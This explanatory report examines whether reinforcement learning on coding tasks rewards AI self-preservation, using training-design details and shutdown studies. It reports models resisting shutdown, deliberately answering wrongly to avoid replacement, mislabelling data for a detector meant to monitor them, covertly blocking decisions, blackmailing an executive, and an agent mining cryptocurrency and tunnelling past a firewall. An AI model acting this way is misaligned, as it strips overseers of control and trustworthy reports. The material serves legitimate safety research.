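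This training rewards self-preserving language directly, but it doesn't reward continuity, because the chatbot scores the same whether or not anyone later deletes it. A model trained this way might later resist a real shutdown, which would be another example of trained behavior spreading, here from what the model says to what it does.

An experimenter can test whether a behaviour was rewarded directly or spread from other training by removing the reward for it and training again. In DeepMind's code for the warehouse, the user can set the probability of interruption to zero. For a new agent trained this way, pressing the button takes four steps and gains nothing, so A2C should learn not to press it. If the agent kept pressing it after thorough training, the cause would have to lie outside the task's rewards. The same comparison would work for a language model, with one copy trained on tasks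 that contain an avoidable early stop and another on the same tasks without it. If only the first copy resisted shutdown afterwards, the reward for staying on would be the likely cause. If both resisted equally, the cause would have to be in the rest of their training, including the text they first learned from.

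## What training tasks reward: resources and information compared with continuity

Researchers designed the off-switch tasks so that an agent could gain by avoiding shutdown. Companies that train language-model agents usually have other aims, such as teaching a model to repair software or search the web. Whether an agent also gains by staying on in their tasks depends on what ends a run, how an unfinished run is scored, and what happens to a run that crashes. Reports from 2025 and 2026 give many of these details.

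### How a rollout ends

In a typical coding task, the agent gets a description of a bug and works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains the software. *Sandman* (2026), a paper about supplying these sandboxes, describes what happens when the agent stops. The training program extracts the agent's changes as a patch, applies them to a clean copy of the software in a separate sandbox, and runs tests that determine the reward. It then releases the sandboxes. A process the agent left running in its own sandbox can't improve the patch after it has been extracted.

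In Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), a coding agent can run commands, search, edit files and submit its work. The rollout ends when the agent submits, fills its context (the text the model can take into account at once), reaches the maximum number of steps, or runs for more than 20 minutes. The agent has no tool for raising these limits. The reward is 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't.

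The usual reset also erases whatever the agent has gathered. In *ME-VLM* (2026), a report on a model for robots and other agents, every rollout of a task starts from an equivalent snapshot of the environment.

### What an unfinished run scores

Robot learners can bootstrap when an episode is cut off, but these recipes mostly score a rollout as a whole, so their designers must decide how to score an unfinished one. *DAPO* (2025) tried three approaches while training a model on mathematics. Correct answers scored 1 and wrong ones −1. At first, the program also penalised any answer that ran past the length limit. The researchers worried that this punished sound reasoning just for being long, so they tried masking, which leaves such answers out of the update. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 30% to 36%.

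Later they added a graded length penalty. Answers could have up to 20,480 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The first 16,384 carried no penalty. Beyond that, the deduction grew steadily until it reached 1 at the limit, so a longer answer earned less even if it was correct. For example, a correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty zone, would score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

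Masking can have the opposite effect. Suppose half of all attempts at a task succeed, and an agent close to the time limit has a patch with a 30% chance of passing. If it submits, its expected advantage is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. If it lets time run out, masking removes the attempt from the update, so nothing discourages what it did. Over many attempts, the agent could become less likely to submit weak patches and more likely to keep going until the limit. This fits a result in *VL Norm* (2025), where masking produced the longest answers on a number puzzle, probably because overlong answers no longer received a penalty. Masking can therefore give the agent an incentive to run longer, but only up to the limit, where the run still ends.

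Together AI has another reason for masking rollouts that reach a limit. An agent sometimes writes a correct patch without knowing it, then goes on to edit unrelated files. If that attempt earned a reward, training would reinforce the pointless edits too. With masking, the agent earns a reward only when it deliberately submits its work, which ends its own run.

For very long tasks, discarding unfinished attempts wastes a lot of computation. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *QwenGyre*, trained models to build whole software projects. In one experiment, rollouts lasted almost two hours on average, and about 6% ran out of time. The training program tested whatever the agent had produced and used that score for training. Neither the length of the run nor the way it ended affected the score.

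Partial credit of this kind can make continuing worthwhile. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to carry out tasks by typing commands, and gave it 1/20 of a point for each check its work passed. The checks ran when the agent finished or reached a limit. An agent whose work would pass seven checks would score 0.35 if it stopped, and would gain another 0.10 if twenty more turns let it pass two more. In experiments with a smaller model, the number of turns grew out of control. In the main run, it roughly doubled, from about 10 to 21, and then levelled off.

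The trained agent does seem slow to give up. In one evaluation it took 94 turns on average, compared with 32 before reinforcement learning. On six tasks that it failed, it continued for 164 to 473 turns until time ran out, while another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took 6 to 40. This persistence could make an agent slower to stop when asked. But training rewarded the agent for passing checks, and it had no practice in resisting interruption because nobody tried to stop it.

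Other training setups, such as the one for a research agent in *Long-MDR* (2026), penalise idling, looping or reaching a cap only in failed rollouts. Successful agents can therefore finish early or carry on when they need to.

| What happens at a limit | Where | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| A punitive reward | The default in *DAPO* | Finishing sooner |
| No update from the rollout | *DAPO* with masking; Together AI | Possibly running on when the work is probably wrong |
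| A deduction that grows near the limit | *DAPO* with the graded penalty | Finishing sooner |
| A score for the work done so far | Wang and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | Running on while it adds to the score |
| A penalty if the attempt failed | *Long-MDR* | Finding a correct answer before the limit |

The way an update is calculated can also favour long runs, even when the reward doesn't. GRPO, a common method that compares several attempts at the same task, originally averaged over the tokens within each attempt before averaging over attempts. A failed attempt with an advantage of −1 therefore penalises each token by 1/1,000 if it has 1,000 tokens, but by only 1/10,000 if it has 10,000. Together AI says this makes incorrect answers longer, and divides by the same fixed length for every attempt instead.

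### Crashed and cancelled runs

Many training programs discard crashed runs, even though a crash looks like the clearest case in which an agent would gain by keeping its run going. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model trained for coding and search, explains that sandboxes sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the model. The program records why each rollout failed and excludes those in which the environment crashed. If more than half of the attempts at a task remain, it repeats some of them to fill the gaps; otherwise it drops the whole group. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on an agent called ROME, describes a program that discards rollouts affected by faulty tools or services and immediately gives the agent a new attempt from the same starting point.

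These rules can remove the incentive to avoid crashes, or even reverse it. Suppose an agent can run a demanding command that crashes the sandbox 20% of the time and leads to success in 80% of the remaining attempts. A gentler command never crashes the sandbox and succeeds 70% of the time. If a crash scores 0, the demanding command succeeds in only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of attempts, so training favours the gentler one. If the program discards crashed runs, the demanding command appears to succeed 80% of the time, so training favours it and the agent would learn to risk crashing its own run.

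How often this happens depends on how well the program can distinguish crashes the agent caused from other crashes. *GLM-5* aims to exclude only environment crashes. But *Let It Flow* also discards rollouts in which the agent repeatedly makes illegal tool calls, which are presumably the agent's own fault. Wang and colleagues exclude rollouts that never get a valid score, but give a zero to the rare attempts that fail so completely that there is no work to assess.

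Some faults still affect rewards. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), sandbox setup errors corrupted the test results for about 6–7% of samples, in effect flipping their rewards. If such flips are random, a rate of 6.5% shrinks every average difference in reward between good and bad behaviour by 13%. The agent then learns more slowly, but it doesn't learn to protect its run, because no action makes a flip less likely.

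The longest runs are also the most likely to drop out of training. Yang and colleagues started 560 runs at a time, kept the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest, so that a few slow runs wouldn't hold up the system. *GLM-5* discards a run if the weights have changed too much since the run began. An agent receives no penalty for a cancelled or discarded run, but a slow strategy loses some of the credit for its successes.

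### Eight attempts at one task

The training program can't give credit for something that all runs share, even when it keeps every run. Suppose an agent attempts the same coding task eight times, the number of attempts per task that Together AI used. It looks up the documentation in four attempts, and three of these succeed, compared with one of the other four. All eight attempts continue until the time limit, when the program tests the work and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

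A common formula for the advantage is

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

where the standard deviation measures how widely the rewards are spread. Here, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1.

| Feature of the attempt | Successes | Failures | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
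| Looked up the documentation | 3 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Did not look it up | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Ran until the limit | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The update makes looking things up more likely. The agent ran until the limit in four attempts that the update strengthens and four that it weakens, so the effects on that behavior roughly cancel. They may not cancel exactly, because the agent's situation differs between attempts, but the group contains no evidence that ending sooner would have been better or worse.

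One group is weak evidence even about whether looking up the documentation helps. If it made no difference, at least three of the four successes would still fall in the half of the group that looked it up about 24% of the time. Training combines thousands of groups, so real differences accumulate while chance differences average out.

The same rule eventually applies to useful habits. Once the agent consults the documentation in every attempt, doing so no longer distinguishes successes from failures, and its average advantage falls to zero. If the agent later skips this step in some attempts and fails more often as a result, training again reinforces consulting the documentation. Protecting continuity differs from this habit if, at every stage of training, attempts that protected it scored no higher than attempts that didn't.

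Yang and colleagues include only one attempt per task in each batch, and their baseline is the score predicted by a second network, called a critic. Here too, if every run ends the same way, the critic's prediction already includes any effect of that ending on the score, so subtracting the prediction removes the effect.

### Why information pays more often than continuity

In most tasks, an agent starts without knowing something it needs, such as which file contains the bug. If it searches in some attempts and guesses in others, the attempts with better information tend to succeed more often, so training rewards searching. Together AI gives anecdotal examples of its agent, trained only on rewards of 0 and 1, learning to test unusual inputs and to look for the project's existing tests to check that a repair hadn't broken anything else.

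Information can be so valuable to an agent that designers have to hide some of it. An agent that could read the tests might write code that passes them without fixing the bug. *Let It Flow* therefore uploads the test files only after the agent has finished, and Yang and colleagues reject tasks that reveal their tests. The agent's run and its knowledge of a particular project both end when the sandbox resets, but by then the knowledge has affected the score, and the habit of searching remains in the weights.

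Some information does not increase an agent's reward. *Long-MDR* penalises repeated searches even when the final answer is correct, because a search that returns what the agent already knows only uses up resources. An agent also wastes turns if it looks elsewhere when the task description already contains everything relevant.

Resources fall between information and continuity in how much training rewards them. An agent may gain by making better use of its computing power, for example by running several tests at once, but it can rarely get more. Yang and colleagues give each sandbox one processor core and small, fixed amounts of memory and disk space, because they would rather run more attempts than better-equipped ones. If every attempt has the same allotment and no action can raise it, acquiring computing power gets no credit, for the same reason that reaching the time limit gets none.

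Some scoring rules also penalise the use of resources. In *Long-MDR*, an agent that calls several tools in the same round gets no reward. The method in *Let It Flow* gives an action less credit the more interactions with the environment separate it from the end. Successful attempts with fewer interactions therefore reinforce their early actions more strongly, which favours using less time.

The standard list of useful means includes information, resources and continuity, but training rewards some of these far more often than others. An agent that learned to value information for its own sake would be overgeneralising from many tasks in which information had helped it. Resources would have helped it in far fewer tasks, and continuity in fewer still.

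### Cryptocurrency mining during training

According to *Let It Flow*, the agent ROME took resources it had not been given. It diverted some of the graphics processors used for training to mine cryptocurrency, and it opened a tunnel to an outside address that could let someone bypass the firewall's protection against incoming connections. The developers first learned of this when the firewall reported suspicious traffic from their training servers. They suspected a break-in, but the alerts kept recurring at times that matched episodes in which the agent was running code. They then found from the logs that the agent had started the activity itself.

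The report calls these behaviours "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" suggests that they helped the agent achieve something, but the report also explains that the tasks neither asked for nor required them. ROME received a positive reward only when its work passed all the tests, and mining cryptocurrency doesn't help to pass a test. The alerts also recurred with no clear pattern over time. If training had rewarded the mining, we would expect it to become more common, though a firewall may not catch every instance.

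Training could still have reinforced the mining by accident. It credits every action in a successful attempt, including those that contributed nothing, which is why Together AI worried about agents that edit random files after solving a task. Over many attempts, such an action should appear about equally often in successes and failures, so the effects should cancel, but over a few attempts they might not. Alternatively, the agent may have drawn on something it learned before reinforcement learning began, such as descriptions of computer attacks.

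The incident is good evidence that an agent can take resources during training without being told to. It gives little support to the idea that training rewards this, and even less to the claim about continuity, because neither the mining nor the tunnel kept ROME's run going or protected its weights.

### The reward arrives only if the agent runs

The strongest objection to this argument is that an agent must be running to earn any reward. Even if the updates never reinforce continuity specifically, a learner that estimates how much reward to expect might therefore attribute some of that reward to running itself, much as the agent in the earlier example came to value the key that opened the door.

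It is hard to tell from training data whether a critic assigns value to the agent being on. Yang and colleagues trained a critic to predict an attempt's final score from what had happened so far, and the average score was about 0.35. A critic could store that average as a general expectation, or it could start from zero and add 0.35 because the agent is on. The two would make the same predictions throughout training, because the agent is always on. Their predictions would differ only for an agent that is off, and the training data include no such case.

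The key was different because the agent visited situations both with and without it, and received more reward when it had the key. Without such a comparison, the idea that running is valuable is one of many that fit the data equally well. A network might happen to adopt it, but training would not have favoured it over the alternatives.

The timing of the reward also weakens the objection. In these coding tasks, the program computes the score after the agent stops. With Together AI's masking, every rewarded attempt ends with the agent choosing to submit. If a feature became valuable just by accompanying every reward, the agent would learn to value stopping as well as running.

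The critic is also a separate network, and the agent doesn't use it to choose actions. Methods such as GRPO don't use a critic. A language model could still form expectations about its own success in its weights, and these might affect how it responds when it first reads that someone plans to switch it off. Whether they do depends on how the model generalises to a situation it never met in training.

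To teach a learner that continuing to run is better than stopping, the training data would need some attempts that ended early and others that continued from a similar position, and those that ended early would have to score worse. The training program would also have to keep the interrupted attempts instead of discarding them as crashes. This would be enough for a critic to learn to predict a lower score when an interruption is approaching. For the agent to learn to prevent the interruption, some of its actions would also have to affect whether it happens.

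Suppose each of the eight attempts now includes a warning that the process will end in five minutes. Four attempts postpone the shutdown, and three of them succeed. Of the other four, only one finishes in time. Postponing the shutdown then has an average advantage of +0.5, the same as looking up the documentation had before. Training on such a task would reinforce self-preservation as readily as any other useful behaviour.

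### Tasks that pay for survival

Some familiar training tasks do have this structure. In CartPole, a standard test for learning algorithms, the agent pushes a cart left and right to balance a pole on it. The agent earns reward for every step until the pole tilts too far or the cart leaves the track. *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moazami and Doerschuk, 2020) points out that surviving in such environments is the same as maximising reward. The paper's agent ignored the ordinary reward and learned only which states were likely to end the episode soon. It solved CartPole with less experience than several standard methods needed.

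To learn what was dangerous, the agent needed examples of both dangerous and safe states, a contrast that coding tasks usually lack. After each failure, the program trained a network to distinguish the last few states before the failure from an equal number of safe ones. Moazami and Doerschuk also note that in Pong, a video game in which the agent has to hit a ball back, it learns nothing about survival from most moments. Any action will do while the ball is travelling away, and the moments that matter come just before the agent misses.

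The same is true of the Hopper robot, which gets a bonus for staying upright, and of games in which the agent has a limited number of lives. In *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) found that deep Q-networks, an early kind of deep learning agent, often didn't learn to avoid catastrophes reliably even within a single task. They could go through thousands of catastrophes before learning to avoid them and might then start repeating them. This suggests that such tasks don't teach agents to value survival in general, since that lesson should at least hold within the task itself.

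This happens because an agent that reliably avoids a disaster has almost no recent experience of one. Continued training on safe situations can then overwrite what the network had learned about dangerous ones, until the agent drifts back into them. Lipton and colleagues observed this even in a version of CartPole. They added a second network that predicted how likely a catastrophe was within the next few steps, and they reduced the agent's reward in proportion to this prediction, a penalty they called "intrinsic fear". In the Atari games Seaquest and Asteroids, they counted every lost life as a catastrophe, and the agents trained with this penalty scored better.

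These agents were small networks, and larger models may forget less. Still, ordinary training hadn't reliably given the agents a fear of dying, even in tasks where dying reduced their reward, so the researchers had to add one.

Such agents also learn something very specific. The danger network for CartPole takes in four numbers: the position and speed of the cart and the angle and rotation speed of the pole, so it can't represent a power switch. An agent that balances a pole perfectly has learned to keep an episode going, but this skill isn't a desire to survive.

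Time limits that an agent can extend are closer to real shutdown. Suppose a coding agent succeeds in 40% of attempts within 60 turns and in 55% if it asks for another 30. Asking raises its expected reward by 0.15, so training would teach it to ask. If each extra turn reduced the reward by 0.01, asking would lower the expected reward by 0.15, and the agent would learn to ask only when the extra turns were likely to help much more than usual.

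If extra turns carry no penalty, an agent that requests them only when its work is unfinished scores the same as one that always requests them, so training can't separate the useful habit from the excessive one. Even a small penalty per turn would separate them, because the agent would lose reward whenever it asked for time it didn't need.

A language model might generalise further than a small network, since it already has a concept of being switched off that covers both a game character's death and the end of its own process. If it trained on many tasks with interruptions it could avoid, each in a different way, a general tendency to keep itself running might be easier to learn than a separate trick for every task. If the only avoidable interruption in its tasks came from a command that uses too much memory, it would more likely learn to watch its memory use.

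## Shutdown tests on released language models

Researchers have tested how released language models respond when someone tries to stop, replace or restrict them. If reinforcement learning has mostly rewarded these models for completing tasks, and only rarely for continuing to run, their resistance should depend on the task, being strongest while it is unfinished and disappearing once it is done. They should also protect a tool as readily as themselves. A model that had learned to value its own continuation would keep resisting after the task was done, and would resist more strongly when it stood to lose more of itself.

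Neither pattern would show what reinforcement learning rewarded. A model may have picked up self-preserving behaviour from human writing, and its developers may later have trained it to accept shutdown. A finished model that resists shutdown in 20% of tests may have resisted in 2% after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning on coding tasks raised the rate. Or it may have resisted in 60% after pretraining, before safety training lowered the rate. To tell these histories apart, researchers would need copies of the model saved before and after each stage, or two copies whose training differed in only one stage. Outsiders seldom have either for a commercial model. Self-preserving behaviour can also arise without reinforcement learning. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), supervised training on single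 exchanges led models to argue for their own continued operation in longer conversations.

### Unfinished maths problems

Some of the highest rates of shutdown resistance come from a test in which shutdown interrupts a task. In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that requesting the next problem would shut it down. According to Thorstad's summary, a model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

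Clearer instructions greatly reduced shutdown resistance. When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to allow shutdown even if it interfered with its current task. When told to put shutdown above any other instruction, it resisted 2% of the time.

The Palisade researchers thought reinforcement learning might be partly responsible. According to Chin's *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), they suggested that training on maths and coding mainly rewards the right final answer, so it may teach models to work around obstacles even when that means ignoring some of their instructions. Palisade Research writes in *Help keep AI under human control* that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks. TRT World reports that in October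 2025 Palisade also pointed to the final, safety-focused stages of training. The test can't show which of these stages is responsible.

If the suggestion about obstacles is right, reinforcement learning could have caused the resistance even if no update ever favoured continuity. A coding agent that learns to get past a missing library or a broken configuration file has learned to treat anything that blocks a passing score as a problem to solve. A shutdown notice halfway through a list of maths problems is another such obstacle.

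Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined the same kind of test in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They built their own version, ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the model's reasoning. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's. They counted anything other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply, even if the model only looked around before complying.

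| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The prompt says that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| The prompt also says that shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

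Each figure comes from 1,000 episodes. o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 episodes each. With no failures in 1,000 episodes, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, but a strong wish to survive would have caused some failures. The warning about wiping threatened the model's weights as well as its current run, and it made no measurable difference. When the answers had already been submitted, no work remained in the run, and all three models let it end.

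Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning helps explain its failures to comply. The model wrote about finishing its main task or saving its progress, and often about the possibility that it faced a puzzle. In 89% of the failures where the prompt had told it to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Sometimes it did nothing because it treated inaction as the way to accept shutdown, so the clarified prompt also told it to keep requesting problems.

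Thorstad discusses both studies because people cite such results as evidence that future AI systems would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. He gives four reasons for doubt. The maths test involved no serious harm. It was one study of one task. Resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came largely from one of the thirteen models, and he thinks the results for most of the others could count as evidence against widespread resistance. The Google DeepMind team removed the behaviour by clarifying the request.

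The last reason is weaker than it looks, because Google DeepMind tested o3 rather than Grok 4, and Palisade had already reduced o3's resistance to 2% with a simple instruction. Ambiguity explains most of what Gemini and o3 did, but it doesn't explain well why Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time after being told to allow shutdown even if that meant not finishing its task. Google DeepMind also found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than its own in its version of the test, and acknowledges that models may have a mild preference against shutdown that this test is too noisy to measure.

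A reader raised a different objection in the comments, arguing that a model that reasons "if they turn me off, I can't finish" is following exactly the logic that Omohundro and Bostrom described, and that clear instructions merely outweigh it. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing the narrow claim that a model acts to prevent a shutdown because it would interrupt its current task from the general claim that reinforcement learning has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The results fit the narrow claim, and the researcher saw no need to add the general one. The commenter replied that a model that works out the value of survival afresh in every session is about as dangerous as one that has a lasting tendency to preserve itself. Even if that is right, only the general claim concerns what training rewarded, since the narrow one requires only that the model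 have a task and some foresight.

### Requests to stop during coding work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested more ordinary interruptions than a shutdown that the model triggers by asking for the next maths problem. The study used 50 tasks or recorded sessions from each of three collections of software work, and inserted a request to stop at ten points in each, using six different wordings. Seven models gave 63,000 responses in all. A model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator.

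Most models stopped almost every time. The overall failure rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 1.4% on SWE-chat (records of real developers at work) and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks). Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. In separate runs of the same tasks with no trusted operator or signature, it failed to stop 47.5% of the time, and the failure rate of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, rose from 0% to 23.0%.

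Models sometimes ignore a stop request because they doubt who sent it. On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common reason they gave for carrying on was that the request looked suspicious. Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop requests in files and query results that the models read while working. The right response was to continue, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored a genuine request, stopped for 26 of the 32. Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none. A test that counts only failures to stop would give Gemini the better score, even though it was more easily fooled.

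Doubt about the sender can't explain every case. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. In 12–26% of failures, depending on the collection, the model explained that the task came first, and in another 5–14% it explained that the task was nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was warned that it had almost used up its budget and ordered to stop, it treated this as a reason to apply its fix quickly. On SWE-bench Verified, 1.2% of requests near the end of a session failed, compared with 0.3% near the beginning. On Terminal-Bench 2, the failure rate peaked in the middle and fell toward the end.

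In all three collections, models resisted least when the request said only that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. This request called for the same response as the others but removed the reason to keep working. A model that valued continuing its run would have had no special reason to accept a cancellation. The differences were small because most rates were already low. On SWE-chat, for example, models failed to stop 0.3% of the time after a cancellation and 2.7% of the time after a plain order to stop.

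*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) also found low rates in realistic, low-stakes tests. Agents took actions that broke their instructions but were useful for many goals, such as preserving themselves, in 86 of 1,680 samples (5.1%). A notice that the agent would be permanently terminated had no clear effect on how often agents took a forbidden shortcut.

These tests could still miss a model that cares about its future. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model would look fully compliant if it persuaded its operator never to ask it to stop. The tested models were also pursuing only the goals in their prompts, and none of the six requests mentioned deletion.

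### Decisions about the agent itself

*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark centered on deletion. A simulated person gives an agent a problem and leaves the decision to it, and the agent discovers that it would lose something by choosing the right solution. For example, a hospital pharmacy agent has to report an incident caused by its own faulty dose checks, although the report will lead to its removal. The benchmark covers nine types of decision, from accepting shutdown to handing work over to a replacement. An AI judge rates how far the agent resists, and fixed rules are used to check the record of its actions for the desired outcome.

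Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation as anything an agent does, for any reason, to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The definition therefore covers preservation of the current run, memory and weights together, and it includes protests followed by compliance. Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes across 15 models. In 70% of those cases, or about 18% of all episodes, the desired outcome never happened.

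The rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models from one developer could differ as much as models from rival companies. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61%, while Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually prevented the desired outcome, often covertly, while Claude Haiku 5.5 mostly stalled. In 43% of its counted cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the human. The judge counted this as delay because the human had already delegated the decision, but the researchers accept that deferring can be reasonable. Excluding those cases would lower its rate to about 35%.

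When Gemini 3.1 Pro could verify the request to stop, it failed to stop in at most 1.1% of responses in each of the three collections of coding work. In the long-conversation test, it blocked the desired outcome in more than half of its episodes. The two tests use different measures, and a single order to stop is much simpler than a long conversation in which the agent must decide for itself. Still, a strong and general drive to survive should have caused more failures to stop in the coding sessions.

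Agents showed self-preservation most often when deciding whether to give up access or computing power, in 69% of episodes. All 15 models showed it in this type of decision, and for 13 of them the rate was the highest or tied for highest. Reporting their own fault ranked second, and accepting shutdown, which most earlier studies had tested, ranked near the middle. This is roughly the order one would expect from agents whose training gave them far more practice in using tools and resources than in prolonging their own runs. But an agent that gives up access may also lose the ability to do its job, and some types of decision had only two scenarios, so the details of one scenario can affect the ranking.

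Zhang and colleagues wrote twelve scenarios by hand and changed one feature at a time to find out what drives the behaviour. In the original scenarios, the agent faces permanent deletion with no backup, the fallback without it will probably fail, the human gives it little guidance, and the human is willing to accept the harm the agent has found.

| Change to the scenario | Outcome blocked | Agent resists and cites its own fate | Agent resists and cites the task |
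|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 10% | 12% |
| Restriction instead of deletion | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| A reliable fallback covers the work | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| The human guides the agent step by step | 17% | 10% | 6% |
| The human puts the people at risk first | 17% | 11% | 6% |

All of these are percentages of all episodes. Replacing deletion with restriction halved the blocked outcomes and removed most of the cases in which agents cited their own fate, but it did not change how often they cited the task. The other three changes halved the cases in which agents cited the task and did not change how often they cited their own fate.

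This is the best evidence so far that finishing the task can't be the only motive. If it were, restriction should have made agents less concerned about their tasks too, since a restricted agent can often still do part of its work. An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, and an agent that never reads about deletion is less likely to mention it. But the drop in blocked outcomes was measured from the agents' actions, so a change in wording can't explain it.

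Results varied widely between models around these averages. Replacing deletion with restriction reduced blocked outcomes by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro's behavior barely changed whichever feature the researchers altered, even though it cited its own fate more often than any other reason. Either it was as averse to restriction as to deletion, or its explanations had little to do with what it did.

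### Whom the behaviour protects

A high rate of self-preservation is hard to interpret unless we know how the agent would have treated something else in its place. Zhang and colleagues therefore built pairs of scenarios that present the same decision but change who would be harmed.

| Decision | First scenario | Rate | Second scenario | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling transcripts to train a detector of deception | The detector will monitor the agent | 21% | It will monitor another agent or a human employee | 7% |
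| Taking a knowledge test | A high score leads to the agent's replacement and the deletion of its weights | 24% | The score changes nothing | 5% |
| Uninstalling itself and deleting its memory | The memory holds the only copy of a free clinic's notes | 54% | The memory holds no such notes | 10% |
| Marking the services that should survive a cost cut | The rule removes an ordinary tool | 64% | The rule removes the agent | 51% |

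In the first two pairs, agents mislabeled transcripts or deliberately answered wrongly more often when their own future was at stake. The increases were 14 and 19 percentage points, and neither is likely to be due to chance. The knowledge test is especially informative because wanting to do the task well would push an agent toward correct answers.

The cost cut shows how a single rate can mislead about self-protection. Agents broke the rule to save themselves in 51% of episodes, but they also broke it to save an ordinary tool in 64%, and none of them cited their own fate. The difference could be chance, so it doesn't show that agents care more about the tool. The result does suggest that most of the 51% came from reluctance to cut any service.

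Concern for other people also explains part of the total. Agents resisted deletion in 10% of episodes when only their own installation and memory were at stake, and in 54% when the deletion would also destroy the clinic's notes. They needed only to tell the human about the notes, so keeping or copying the memory went further than necessary. Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol cited other people more often than any other reason, and they mostly objected openly. In 47 of Kimi K3's 67 cases of self-preservation, its recorded reasoning was mainly about the people who depended on it. But this concern doesn't explain why agents treated a detector aimed at themselves differently from one aimed at a human employee.

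The reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, focused more on the model itself. It mentioned the model's survival in 45–67% of episodes in most versions of the scenarios, but in only 4% when the model faced restriction instead of deletion. Survival was the main subject of the reasoning in 35 of the model's 79 cases of self-preservation, but its messages to the human disclosed this in only 17 of those 35. Counting only the reasons that models give to humans may therefore understate how often they reason about their own fate.

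### Characters learned from human writing

A model could behave like this because it is continuing a familiar story. In many novels and films, machines fight to stay on, and a test with a threatened AI, a secret and a deadline resembles their plots. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues put 16 models from several companies in such a situation. As Chin describes it, each model handled a fictional company's email and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. With the less harmful options removed, several models blackmailed the executive. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55.1% of the time when it wrote that it believed the events were real, but 6.5% of the time when it wrote that someone was testing it.

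In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) later considered three possible causes of the behaviour: training had accidentally rewarded it, training for other abilities had generalised in a harmful way, or safety training had left a gap in which the model fell back on what it had learned from text. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary chats without tools, while the test required the model to act on its own.

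Several experiments support the idea that the model was playing a character. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied only to the Claude character. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced harmful behaviour, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on such stories together with documents describing how Claude should behave cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Training on examples in which the model advised a user about an ethical dilemma also worked well, even though the model faced no threat in them.

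In training examples, the reasoning behind a choice mattered more than the choice itself. Training on about 10,000 examples of refusing to misbehave in very similar situations lowered the average misbehavior rate across three tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also reasoned about the model's values lowered it to about 3%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on these tests, so the 2025 results don't describe Anthropic's newer models.

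These experiments are among the few that change one stage of training at a time, but they don't completely rule out reinforcement learning as a cause, because a remedy can work without acting on the original cause. Kutasov and colleagues also rely on the finding that behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning, but that experiment used tasks that teach a model to avoid harm, so it doesn't show what long training on coding tasks would have done. The models that resorted to blackmail also often explained it in terms of their assigned goal. One wrote that its main purpose was to serve American interests and that decommissioning would end its ability to do so. Omohundro's chess robot follows the same reasoning, which the model may have worked out itself or copied from a story.

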